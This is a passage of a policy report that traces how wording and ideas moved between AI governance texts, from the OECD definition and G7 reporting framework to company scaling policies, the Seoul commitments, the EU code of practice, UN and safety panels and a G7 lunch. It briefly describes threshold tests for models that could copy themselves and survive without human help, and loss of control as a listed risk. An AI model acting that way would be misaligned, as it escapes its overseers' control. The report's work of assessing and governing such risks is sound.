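The OECD presents this as a clarification of what organisations should disclose. A company whose models are hard to explain would welcome the qualifier, but so would a ministry that uses such models or a scientist who doubts that anyone can explain them in plain words. The older text also left organisations some discretion, since it asked for information "appropriate to the context". The origin of the qualifier is unknown without the drafts, and would be a good subject for a records request to several member governments.

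### From the OECD to the AI Act and the treaty

The AI Act's definition and the OECD's 2023 version share 30 consecutive words. Two groups of drafters could not have written these independently, so one borrowed from the other or both used a common draft. It is harder to determine who borrowed from whom.

There is good evidence that the OECD's work shaped the Act. IAPP's *OECD updates its definition of artificial intelligence* (2023), published two days after the OECD's decision, cited a press report that the new definition would inform the one in the Act. In the Act's introductory text, the European Commission's *Recital 12* calls for a definition "closely aligned with the work of international organisations". Sun and colleagues note that the Act does not cite the OECD by name. The European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025)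 cite it, but for the phases of a system's life. Under the strict rule used here, the link is probable, though close to certain.

The OECD, in turn, replaced "real" with "physical" partly to match other international processes, and it hoped the update would bring its definition into line with policymaking in the EU and Japan. The European Parliament's amendments to the Act had already used "explicit or implicit objectives" and "physical or virtual environments" in June 2023, five months before the OECD adopted them, though members of parliament may have known what the OECD was preparing. Sun and colleagues describe the relation as a feedback loop, which is more accurate than describing it as one-way influence from the OECD on the EU.

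The Act also kept the 2019 wording on autonomy that the OECD had just dropped, so its drafters evidently did not copy the new definition in full.

The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024) records that the OECD took part in negotiating the Council's treaty and that the drafters took their definition from the OECD's November 2023 revision. The treaty's December 2023 draft already had the new wording, weeks after the OECD adopted it. The final text changes one verb, so that outputs "may" rather than "can" influence environments.

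Some of the experts' wording from 2019, such as "machine-based system", now appears in a binding EU law and a treaty. This doesn't mean that the 55 members influenced what those texts require, because a definition determines only which systems a law covers, and others decided what duties apply to those systems.

Borrowing can even cause unintended problems. Sun and colleagues find that OECD documents have used "AI model" in several conflicting senses, including a representation of the outside world and any function that turns inputs into outputs. This inconsistency did little harm in voluntary texts, and the OECD deliberately left liability out of its 2024 memorandum on the definition. But the AI Act gives model providers and system providers different duties, so it needs a clear boundary between models and systems.

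### From the G7 code to a questionnaire

The G7's code of conduct lists 11 actions for organisations that develop advanced AI, such as assessing risks and reporting incidents. Kerry and colleagues say the promises companies made to the White House in 2023 became the basis for the code. The dates fit, but Kerry and colleagues did not write the code, so the link is probable but not certain.

In 2024, under Italy's presidency, the G7 asked the OECD to develop a way of monitoring whether companies were following the code, according to the *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* (2024). The resulting questionnaire is voluntary and, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, built around the code's 11 actions. CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* lists the questionnaire's seven areas,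 which include risk identification, information security, governance, content authentication and safety research.

The OECD's *Shaping trustworthy AI* states that experts from government, business, academia and civil society helped design the questions, and that a pilot followed in mid-2024. A task force of outside organisations informed the work. Company involvement in the design is documented, but it is unknown who proposed, softened or removed any particular question.

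Participation has grown since the launch in February 2025.

| Date | What the figure counts | Number |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Companies that promised to report | 13 |
| April 2025 | Organisations whose reports the OECD published first | 19 |
| September 2025 | Reports in the OECD's analysis of the first round | 25 |
| May 2026 | Organisations that promised to use version 2.0 | More than 50 |

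Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* lists 13 companies at the launch, all American or Japanese, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* announced the first 19 reports as coming from "organisations", and the first round included research and educational institutions as well as companies. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Reporting Framework* calls them "19 companies", a small error that would put the research and educational institutions in the wrong category on a map of influence.

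Version 2.0 came out on 28 May 2026, and the OECD (2026) published a list of organisations that had pledged to use it, including Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Anthropic and the Japanese telecoms group NTT, which both took part in the first round, are not on the list, although organisations can report without having pledged. Meta was on neither the 2025 list nor the 2026 one.

Many of the newcomers are French, including Capgemini, Criteo and the Paris transport operator RATP. France held the G7 presidency and the launch took place in Paris, so the list partly reflects who did the recruiting. Another newcomer is a preparatory school. The OECD opened version 2.0 to small organisations and to those that only use AI, which may well spread good practice. But the rise from 25 reports to more than 50 pledges does not mean that twice as many developers of advanced AI are now open to scrutiny.

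The pledges show only how many organisations intended to take part in the second round, so the reports themselves are needed to establish how many did and how fully they answered. The OECD accepts reports all year, and asked for them by 1 September 2026 for its next review.

### What the first reports show

The OECD's analysis of the first round found that leading developers were taking significant steps to make their systems more robust and secure, according to Zawya's *OECD report finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers* (2025). Many described increasingly sophisticated risk evaluations, including adversarial testing, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Large technology companies tended to have more advanced practices than other developers. Tools that mark content as AI-made, such as watermarks, were uncommon outside some large firms.

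These findings rest on what the organisations wrote about themselves. A single round of responses cannot show that methods are becoming more sophisticated, except where a respondent describes its own earlier practice. Respondents also volunteered, so careless developers are probably under-represented.

The reports are still useful because the OECD publishes every response in full under the organisation's name, so a journalist or former employee can compare it with what the company did. But the OECD warns that taking part does not amount to compliance with any other framework, and CADE adds that being on the OECD's list of participants is not an endorsement or a certificate.

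We do not know whether the code changed how any company manages risk. A company that already tested its models for dangerous abilities could describe those tests under the relevant heading of the questionnaire without changing them. Evidence of a change would be a practice that began after the company joined and an internal record that the questionnaire prompted it. The Japanese ministry reports that participants named several internal benefits from reporting. This is some evidence of an effect, but the participants chose to take part, and the ministry belongs to the government that started the process.

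### Companies that help write the questions they answer

The case for involving companies is mostly practical. Their staff know which records exist, which terms their engineers use and which questions would produce only vague answers. Version 2.0, which organisations in seven countries piloted, shows the value of such testing. It now separates model developers, application developers and deployers (organisations that use AI systems in their work), so that each can focus on the questions relevant to its role. Answering is voluntary, so the framework also depends on goodwill. A questionnaire written without the companies might have been tougher but received no replies from the firms that matter most.

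Critics can fairly object that the companies have a conflict of interest, because they gain if the questions cover policies rather than results. A company can describe an impressive testing policy without revealing how often its models failed. The OECD says the questions guide organisations in reporting on their "practices and policies". Companies also help promote the framework. The Indian technology company Infosys co-hosted an event about it with the OECD and Japan's ministry in February 2026, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework*, and later pledged to report.

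Companies had limited room to shape the questionnaire because the code had already set the 11 actions it would cover, and people from governments, universities and civil society also helped design the questions. But if Kerry and colleagues are right about the code's origins, some of those actions came from the companies' own promises. The same firms would then have supplied some of the material for the code, helped write the questions about it and answered them.

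High participation does not show whether this made the questions too easy, because companies would readily answer questions that were either clear and sensible or harmless. A better test would compare the 2024 pilot questions with those used at the launch and in version 2.0, and look for dropped requests for figures, failures or outside test results. The OECD describes version 2.0 as "simpler", which could mean that it removed duplication or questions companies found awkward. The comments organisations submitted during the two pilots would help to show which.

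## Following company safety policies into the Seoul commitments and the EU code of practice

In 2023 a small group of AI safety researchers proposed that developers decide in advance which abilities would make a model too dangerous for their current safeguards. A developer would promise to stop if a model reached that point before better safeguards were ready. Two years later, this idea was part of a code that companies can use to comply with EU law. Its path is easier to trace than that of the wording of the OECD principles, because most of the texts are public and several name their contributors. The same three grades (documented, probable and unknown) apply to each link.

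### The first policies

METR is an American nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. In 2023 it was still called ARC Evals and belonged to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which the researcher Paul Christiano co-founded. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) explains that such a policy should cover limits, protections, evaluation, the response if a model passes a limit, and accountability.

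If a model could guide an amateur through making a biological weapon, its developer would need safeguards that reliably stop users from getting this help, and security that stops thieves from copying the model. The developer should not deploy the model, even internally, without those safeguards. If the security is inadequate, the developer should lock down the model as well as it can and build no more models with that ability.

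Anthropic does not appear to have been the source, although its first policy took effect on 19 September 2023, a week before METR published its page. Anthropic (2023) described its commitments as "in the spirit of" a framework that Christiano and ARC Evals were developing, and thanked ARC Evals for substantial advice. METR also credits Christiano with much of the content and design.

Anthropic's version has numbered AI safety levels, loosely modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it made catastrophic misuse substantially more likely than search engines and textbooks already do, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks that test whether it could copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic promised to pause scaling or delay releases whenever its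 safety measures fell behind, and to define the tests for level 4 before it trained any level 3 model.

The idea that spread to governments came only partly from companies. Its main designers worked at a nonprofit, although ARC Evals had tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic, and Christiano had run a research team at OpenAI. Anthropic also credited emerging policy proposals in Britain, the EU and the United States, so governments had already had some influence on the company.

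METR wrote that it designed these policies as a first step for companies, not policymakers, but hoped they would also be a testbed for later regulation. It revised the page on 26 October 2023, after readers worried that the page presented company policies as a substitute for regulation, so the archived original is the better source for comparing its wording with later texts.

### Into the British government's papers

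The route into the British government is well documented. On 7 September 2023, the UK government's *Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023) report announced that Christiano had joined the taskforce's advisory board. ARC Evals was one of the taskforce's first partners and would work on risk assessment ahead of the Bletchley summit. That month, the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, asked leading companies to publish their safety policies. METR's page cites a speech in which she discussed responsible scaling.

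The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) came out on 27 October, days before the summit. It lists nine processes for developers of the most advanced models. Six came from promises that companies had made to the White House in July, but "responsible capability scaling" did not. For this process, the paper suggests that companies set risk thresholds in advance, commit to safeguards for each one, and prepare to pause if they reach a threshold without the safeguards. The government's press release, *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, noted that several companies were already putting the approach into action.

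The paper thanks nine organisations, including ARC, and four Oxford academics for help that included commenting on drafts and suggesting practices. This confirms that ARC took part, but the acknowledgement does not list individual contributions, so it is only probable that ARC supplied the section on capability scaling.

Independent invention is a poor explanation for the similarities between the three texts. They appeared within six weeks, and all linked a model's dangerous abilities to safeguards fixed in advance and to a possible pause. The people involved overlapped and the names were nearly identical. Independent invention is still possible, because setting a limit in advance and acting on it is ordinary risk management, and the British paper itself describes risk acceptance criteria as standard in many other fields.

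A common adviser is a much better explanation for the resemblance. Christiano helped to shape Anthropic's policy and also advised the British taskforce, so the two texts could be similar without Anthropic having had any effect on the British one. In that case, the influence on the government would have come from a research nonprofit rather than a company. The government did show the paper to the companies before publication, but it didn't record what, if anything, they changed.

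Governments also influenced the companies, which published their policies because a minister had asked for them. Her request listed capability scaling as one of the topics, which gave any company that had never considered thresholds a reason to write some.

### The provisions side by side

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, Britain and South Korea announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Three of them (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) had already released detailed frontier safety policies, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). The others promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

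The EU's code of practice followed in July 2025. Its *Safety & Security Chapter* concerns only companies whose models pose "systemic risk", the AI Act's category for the most advanced general-purpose models. The table compares the main provisions.

| | Anthropic, 2023 | UK paper, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | EU chapter, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What a threshold measures | Dangerous abilities | Risk, linked to dangerous abilities | Severe risk, judged by abilities or in other ways | Abilities, with other measures allowed as well |
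| How early to set it | Level 4 tests before training a level 3 model | In advance | In advance | At least one tier the model has not reached |
| If safeguards aren't ready | Pause scaling or delay release | Prepare to pause | "In the extreme", do not develop or deploy | Do not proceed until the risk is acceptable |
| Who sets the limit | The company | The company, after consulting outsiders | The company, with input from "trusted actors" | The company, which must justify it to the EU's AI Office |
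| Status | Company promise | Suggestions | Voluntary pledge | Voluntary way to meet binding duties |

The Seoul commitments strengthened one part of the British paper by turning preparations for a pause into a promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks the company cannot keep below its threshold. They were looser about how companies could define thresholds, allowing definitions based on what a model can do, how people would use it, or the company's safeguards. They also replaced the British suggestion that companies tell the government when a model reaches a threshold with a general promise to share sensitive details with trusted actors "as appropriate". Companies could change their approach later if they explained the change publicly.

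The EU chapter went back to defining tiers by measurable abilities and added much more outside scrutiny. Companies must give the AI Office their full framework and a report on each model, and must give independent evaluators access to their models, with some exceptions. They must also leave a safety margin for errors in their tests and estimate when they will reach the next tier.

CSET points out that under the chapter each provider still decides how much risk is acceptable, although it has to set its criteria beforehand and so can't relax them just before a release. Governments had agreed at Seoul to develop shared thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, but the chapter contains no common numerical limit.

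The chapter is more lenient than Anthropic's 2023 policy in exempting a model from the security commitment if anyone can already download a more capable one. The exemption has some logic, since a thief would gain little from stealing the weaker model. But Anthropic had refused to measure its own risk against other companies' models because it feared a "race to the bottom".

The British paper very probably influenced the Seoul commitments. The British government helped to announce both, and both combine thresholds set in advance, planned safeguards and a decision not to proceed. It is unknown who drafted the Seoul sentences.

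The link from Seoul to the EU is also probable. The chapter's list of main risks takes account of unspecified "international approaches". The chapter also requires a tier that the model has not yet reached. This requirement is in neither the British paper nor the Seoul text, but it resembles Anthropic's promise to define the next level early, so the drafters may have worked directly from company policies. They could also have thought of it themselves, because a set of thresholds is useless once a model has passed them all.

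The British and EU efforts also shared advisers. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, sat with Christiano on the British taskforce's board before the European Commission chose him to chair the code's working group on technical safeguards. One of his vice-chairs was Nitarshan Rajkumar, who in early 2023 had been the British technology department's only researcher on advanced AI. Either man could have brought the idea to Brussels even if nobody there had read the Seoul text.

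Since then, the code has started to shape company policies in turn. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a template that any developer may copy, draws mainly on the EU chapter and less on the earlier company policies. If a company adopted it, the company's policy would resemble the EU text because of the template, not because of corporate influence on the EU.

Databases differ on whom they treat as the source of the Seoul text. AGORA, an online archive of AI governance documents, lists *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024) as the proposal of a private-sector company. The British government's website files the same text as "Guidance". Each label is half right, because governments organised the pledge and companies made it. Importing either label without checking would get the direction of influence wrong.

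### Who kept the Seoul promises

The best-known count of how many companies met the Seoul commitments comes from the Seoul Commitment Tracker, run by the American watchdog group The Midas Project. By the tracker's count after the February 2025 deadline, six companies had fully met them, four had partly met them and six had fallen short, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency.

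The standard for a full pass was strict, and The Midas Project (2025) reported that most of the 16 companies, including Meta, Mistral AI and xAI, had not met every component of the promise. The tracker grades each policy as written, and the company's conduct only where there is evidence of it. The six companies that passed therefore had adequate written policies, but this doesn't prove that they would stop a dangerous model. Grading the policies also takes judgement, so another assessor could pass or fail different companies.

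The record looks better if the standard is only whether a company has published a safety policy. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) analysed nine company policies in addition to the original three, for a total of twelve, and noted that IBM and Samsung had issued similar documents. These figures don't contradict the tracker's, because METR examined published policies and their common parts, while The Midas Project assessed whether each company had done everything it promised. METR also did not limit itself to the original 16 companies.

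The tracker's count can't be taken as the position at the end of 2026, because companies can publish or revise a framework at any time, and a policy that met the criteria in February 2025 may since have become weaker. Updating the count would mean applying the same criteria to the current versions, then looking for cases where a model reached a threshold, since only those cases test whether a company keeps its word.

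The effect of the commitments on company behaviour is even harder to establish. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had policies before Seoul, so the commitments cannot have prompted them. Companies that published their first framework between May 2024 and February 2025 are better evidence that the commitments mattered, particularly if they cited them. But some of these companies may have been planning a policy anyway because customers, investors or the coming EU rules demanded one.

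### How the EU drafted its code

The AI Act sets duties for companies that provide general-purpose models but leaves much of the detail to a code of practice. The European Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting, 13 of them according to The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*. They chaired four working groups: on transparency and copyright, on risk assessment, on technical safeguards, and on governance. Nearly 1,000 stakeholders, along with representatives of member states, could join the plenary, according to the European Commission's *First Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*.

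The first draft of the code appeared on 14 November 2024, the second on 19 December and the third in March 2025. The Commission published the final version on 10 July 2025. Participants sent hundreds of written comments between versions.

Companies that provide models also had their own channel. The European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024) stated that each draft reflected the views of participants in the working groups and in separate "Provider Workshops". This documented access went beyond what advocacy groups got from the working groups. The practical case for it was the same as for involving companies in the G7 questionnaire. But the workshops also let companies raise objections with the drafters when their critics were not present to respond.

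The successive drafts are useful evidence, but a sentence that stayed the same from the first draft to the second wasn't necessarily accepted by everyone. In the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chairs explained that a passage might be unchanged only because they hadn't got to it yet, and that feedback they had included might not be kept.

Counting commitments is also misleading, because two can be merged without losing any content. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had 16 commitments on systemic risk and the final version has ten, which could be a large cut or just tidier drafting. The decision to leave out key performance indicators is more telling, since they would have given outsiders something to measure. The Commission had said that the final code would include them where relevant. The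 third draft had none, and the chairs told readers not to expect any later, saying they had sharpened the reporting duties instead.

### Discrimination, draft by draft

Birhane and colleagues claim that the code "was diluted at each stage until protections for human rights were made optional". They cite this as an example of governments weakening their own rules, and note that industry took part in the drafting. Discrimination is a good test of the claim because it was on the first draft's list of systemic risks and advocacy groups complained when it was moved.

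| Version | Treatment of discrimination |
|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | One of six listed systemic risks, if large-scale and illegal |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Off the main list and on a list of optional risks |
| Final code, July 2025 | Not among the four risks that every company must assess, but an example to draw on when looking for others |

The first draft's list, as summarised in Mondaq's *EU Unveils First Draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, also covered cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, automated AI research and large-scale manipulation. In its comments on that draft, the digital rights group CDT (2024) argued that the entry on discrimination was too narrow. It said the term "large-scale" could lead to small minorities getting lower priority, although they most need protection from discrimination. It also wanted to delete "illegal",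 because nobody yet knew how discrimination law would apply to these models.

The text then moved in the opposite direction. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) objected that the draft now treated discrimination and privacy as optional, even though the AI Act's introductory text lists harmful bias, discrimination and harm to privacy as examples of risk.

The final chapter requires every company to assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Companies must also search for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, drawing on examples such as non-discrimination and privacy. In its *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), ALLAI, a Dutch group that promotes responsible AI, also reads the final code as requiring companies to consider fundamental rights.

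But a company can consider discrimination and conclude that it is not a systemic risk of its model, which it cannot do for the four main risks. If it decides that discrimination is a systemic risk, it has to assess it, though it may use other criteria where capability tiers aren't suitable.

Birhane and colleagues are right that the code gives less protection against discrimination than the first draft did. "Optional" describes the third draft well but is too strong for the final text, which makes the search compulsory and leaves only its result open. "At each stage" is wrong for this category, because the final wording is firmer than the third draft's. The EU's discrimination and privacy rules also continue to apply alongside the chapter, which matters in judging how much the public lost.

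It is unclear whether companies caused the change. The provider workshops gave them an opportunity to influence the list, and a shorter compulsory list suited them. But CDT itself blamed a narrow reading of the AI Act, under which a systemic risk has to result from the capabilities of the most advanced models. Discrimination is hard to fit into this reading because much simpler systems can also discriminate. The final chapter makes a link to such capabilities an essential feature of any systemic risk. The chairs defended the same reading in public, and it would have led to the same change without any lobbying.

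The change to another category, automated AI research, gives some support to the legal explanation. It too was on the first list but is not one of the final four, though the definition of loss of control now mentions models that create or improve other models. People who worry about catastrophic risks care a great deal about this category, so a campaign aimed only at human rights would not explain why it is no longer listed separately.

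Companies may also have influenced the EU code more gradually, in a way that the drafts alone would not reveal. Anthropic's 2023 policy covered only catastrophic risks and left bias, misinformation and toxicity to the company's other work. Its main concerns were weapons, cyberattacks and models that act on their own, which are close to three of the four risks in the final EU code. Drafters who modelled risk management on company policies may have adopted this narrower scope too. That would be a form of corporate influence, but it would have happened before the first workshop, and ARC Evals had focused on much the same dangers.

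The available evidence does not show what role, if any, industry played in moving discrimination. The most useful records would be the companies' written comments and the notes of the provider workshops from November 2024 to March 2025, which could show whether any company argued for the narrow reading of the Act before the chairs adopted it. The second draft would help date the change.

### The replies, and who signed

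In their closing statement, the chairs and vice-chairs responsible for the safety chapter acknowledged "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints", and said that the text incorporated feedback from providers, civil society and independent experts. They still considered it the best framework of its kind in the world. They also urged the Commission to apply the systemic risk duties only to the frontier of AI, and had drafted the chapter assuming it would cover about 5 to 15 companies. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the chairs warned that hundreds of models might pass that mark within a few years.

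The Commission's executive vice-president, Henna Virkkunen, described the code more favourably, as "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and "aligned with their needs", according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*. She was inviting companies to sign, so she was partly promoting the code. Critics could quote her words as an admission that the code favoured companies, but "stakeholders" also included the advocacy groups and academics in the working groups, so the words don't show whose needs came first.

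Some companies thought the code went too far. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the AI Act. xAI signed only the safety chapter and, according to Outlook Business (2025), considered the rules on transparency and copyright harmful. The American government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign (Bertuzzi, 2025, *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*).

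These objections show that the companies did not get everything they wanted, but they don't refute the claim that the code was diluted. A company can win several concessions and still dislike the result, and public complaints can be tactical. xAI's choice suggests that, for at least one developer, capability thresholds were not the most contentious part of the code.

Bertuzzi reported that signatories to the code expected lighter scrutiny and smaller fines, and the Commission promises them less paperwork and more legal certainty. A signature is therefore weak evidence that a company helped to write the code or likes its contents.

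Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) counted 26 early signatories on 1 August 2025. By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed 21, plus xAI for the safety chapter. The Commission's page doesn't explain the difference. Many of the signatories are small. If the chairs were right that at most 15 companies would have systemic risk duties, at least seven of these 22 have none.

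Nine of the 16 companies that first made the Seoul commitments have signed the code's safety chapter: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. The other seven are G42, Inflection AI, Meta, Naver, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai. Some of these may not offer a model in the EU that the chapter would cover, and those that do can show compliance with the AI Act by other means, so their absence does not mean that they have broken the Act or the Seoul commitments.

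Mistral AI and xAI are listed as signatories even though The Midas Project found in February 2025 that they fell short of their Seoul promises. The incentives had changed by the time they signed, because nobody could fine a company for breaking the Seoul commitments, whereas the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for these models since 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

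## Following scientific panels and executives into UN and summit texts

Company safety policies can be traced through public drafts, but scientific panels and private meetings between executives and heads of government leave patchier records. Diplomats may never open the hundreds of pages a panel publishes. Even if a remark at a private lunch changed a president's mind, the lunch leaves only a guest list and some anonymous quotations.

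In 2026, governments received two scientific assessments of AI, the G7 leaders had lunch with the heads of the leading American developers, and in November several governments and ten companies signed a declaration on AI safety. Each link is again graded as documented, probable or unknown.

### Two panels of scientists

The International AI Safety Report began at the 2023 Bletchley summit, where governments agreed to support a shared assessment of the science. The British government appointed Yoshua Bengio to lead it and supplies the secretariat. Bengio later chaired a working group on the EU code. About 100 experts took part in the first full edition, published in January 2025. Thirty countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN nominated an advisory panel that commented on drafts, but the writers kept control of the content. The acknowledgements list companies as reviewers, including Anthropic,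 Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, alongside civil society groups. A second edition followed in February 2026.

As with the British government's 2023 paper, the acknowledgements show only that reviewers took part. They leave out shareholdings, consulting fees and research grants, so anyone checking for conflicts of interest needs the writers' own disclosures.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is newer and has a more formal mandate. The General Assembly created it by resolution in August 2025 to write an annual report on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, Minkara writes on the website of the UN Information Center in Washington. Its 40 members come from universities, companies, civil society, governments and international organisations, and serve until February 2029.

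Several UN bodies reviewed more than 2,600 candidates for the UN's AI panel, according to Newswav's *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm*. The Secretary-General recommended 40 of them, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. The United States asked for a recorded vote (*UN Launches Global AI Panel with 40 Experts*), and its representative called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Governments therefore voted on who would write for the UN, whereas they nominated advisers to the safety report's writers.

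The United Nations describes members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence as serving in a personal capacity, independent of any government, company or institution. This means they don't represent their employers, but they may still receive a salary from a company or own shares in one. The panel's *Preliminary Report* (2026) lists members by name and country, without employers. A map based only on that list would show no ties to companies, although some members come from the private sector.

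The sharpest criticism of the panel's safeguards came a week after the report. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, point out that the panel named its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but gave no amounts or conditions, and published no declarations of members' interests. Other scientific bodies handle such declarations in different ways:

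- The European Medicines Agency publishes each expert's form in a searchable database.
- The World Health Organization discloses experts' interests ahead of meetings and reports.
- The IPCC, the UN's climate panel, keeps individual forms confidential, and a standing committee reviews them.

Tucker and colleagues want the UN panel to publish individual declarations and to set up a committee that can exclude members from decisions where they have a conflict of interest. They say the missing declarations are not evidence of capture. They set a decent example themselves by disclosing that Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that proposed the panel, and that the website that ran their article has taken money from the Omidyar Network.

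The gap goes back to the founding resolution. Governments could not agree on detailed operating principles and settled for a vague text, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. At the IPCC, a plenary of all member states decides the rules on conflicts of interest. But member states also approve the IPCC's summary for policymakers line by line, which gives them considerable power over what the scientists can say. The safety report does not need such approval, and Tucker and colleagues find it unclear whether the UN panel will need it.

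Companies may affect the panel's conclusions more through its sources than through its members. The preliminary report warns that developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems. Yet its claims about what AI can do rest heavily on evidence that Tucker and colleagues call developer-produced or "developer-adjacent", including benchmark scores and estimates of how quickly the length of tasks AI agents can complete is doubling. "Developer-adjacent" is a loose label, since METR, the nonprofit best known for such estimates, is not a developer, although it has worked closely with several. But the basic complaint is fair, because a panel with no company employees could still reproduce companies' views if only companies had measured what it was writing about.

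Tucker and colleagues also ask why the report gives so much space to advanced models and catastrophic risk, a focus they say resembles the research interests of prominent members. The resemblance could come from how members were selected, or the members could have judged these risks the most pressing. Minutes showing how the panel chose its topics would help show which explanation is right.

### Looking for the panels in official texts

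The UN panel's first report came out in New York on 1 July 2026, according to CADE's *The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The UN timed it to inform the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting of governments and other participants in Geneva that month. The process guarantees that governments receive the report, so its presence at the Dialogue is not evidence that they used it.

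Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), a declaration that governments and companies signed in November, is a better place to look because it lists the work it builds on. The list includes the G7's Hiroshima Process, the Seoul commitments, the G7's meeting on AI in Évian, a UN Security Council meeting in September and a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", but it includes neither scientific report.

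The drafters may still have read both reports. The Call's main concerns include cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, which the International AI Safety Report also covers. But the EU code and several company policies cover them too, so the drafters could have taken them from any of these sources. Influence could also have come through Bengio, whose research organisation, LawZero, signed the Call. The influence of both reports on the Call remains unknown. A researcher could search the Call for something more distinctive, such as a definition or threshold that first appeared in one of the reports.

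### The lunch in Évian

The G7 leaders met in Évian-les-Bains, France, from 15 to 17 June 2026. On the last morning, *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (Chan, 2026) reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic were due at a working lunch on the "safe, rapid and effective deployment" of AI.

All three attended. Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026) also lists executives from Meta, Mistral AI, Cohere and Salesforce, along with President Trump and three members of his cabinet. PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026) adds the heads of the German developer Black Forest Labs and the British video company Synthesia. Chan had also expected Italy's Domyn and Japan's Sakana AI. Both probably attended, because *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox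 Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) counts chief executives from every G7 country and one from India.

The executives' requests are harder to establish because the lunch was private. Two anonymous people told CNBC that Amodei and Hassabis had called for a US-led coalition to shape international rules (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*). One source said Amodei wanted cooperation on access to advanced models, trade in chips, and the risks of cyberattacks and bioterrorism, with China left out. OpenAI told reporters that Altman had asked for an international forum that would set accepted standards for testing, provide impartial analysis of risks and give countries a place to cooperate. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, added that the United States would lead such a process.

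Constantin's headline went further, with the claim that "Canada said yes". The evidence is a CNBC report in which anonymous sources said that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, had agreed that the United States could play a leading role. Carney declined to comment publicly. On a map, this justifies an arrow labelled "agreed, according to anonymous sources", but not listing Canada as a member of a coalition that did not yet exist.

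*Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron, President of the Republic* (2026) lists the nine statements the leaders adopted at the summit, none of which was about advanced AI. The G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026) has one paragraph on the subject. In it, the leaders asked their finance ministers and central bankers to discuss AI's opportunities and risks further, and asked a G7 group of cyber experts to share information and identify best practices. The statement does not mention a coalition or a testing forum.

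Bitter reports that the leaders agreed to "impartial evaluations and common standards" for assessing AI models and algorithmic systems, which sounds much like Altman's request. This wording is not in the growth statement, and Bitter does not name its source. The most likely source is the leaders' call for a safer digital space for minors. If so, the agreement is about protecting children online, and it would be a mistake to count it as a win for a forum on advanced AI.

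The lunch could hardly have changed the statements. The executives spoke on the day the leaders published them, and Macron thanked the officials who had worked on the texts for months. The missing coalition is therefore weak evidence that the executives lacked influence. The passage on cybersecurity, which fits one of Amodei's requests, is likewise weak evidence that he had influence. Testing either claim would require records of the companies' meetings with the sherpas, the officials who negotiate G7 texts for their leaders.

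The growth statement gives companies further access by naming "tech companies" among those the finance ministers should work with. That paragraph does not mention advocacy groups or unions.

Macron's announcement at his press conference was closer to what the executives wanted. He said the leaders had agreed to build a platform for a number of democracies to set common standards for advanced models and share what they learned about security. Ministers were to finalise the work in September. Altman had asked for testing standards, and a platform limited to democracies would exclude China, as Amodei reportedly wanted. Macron did not say that the United States would lead the platform.

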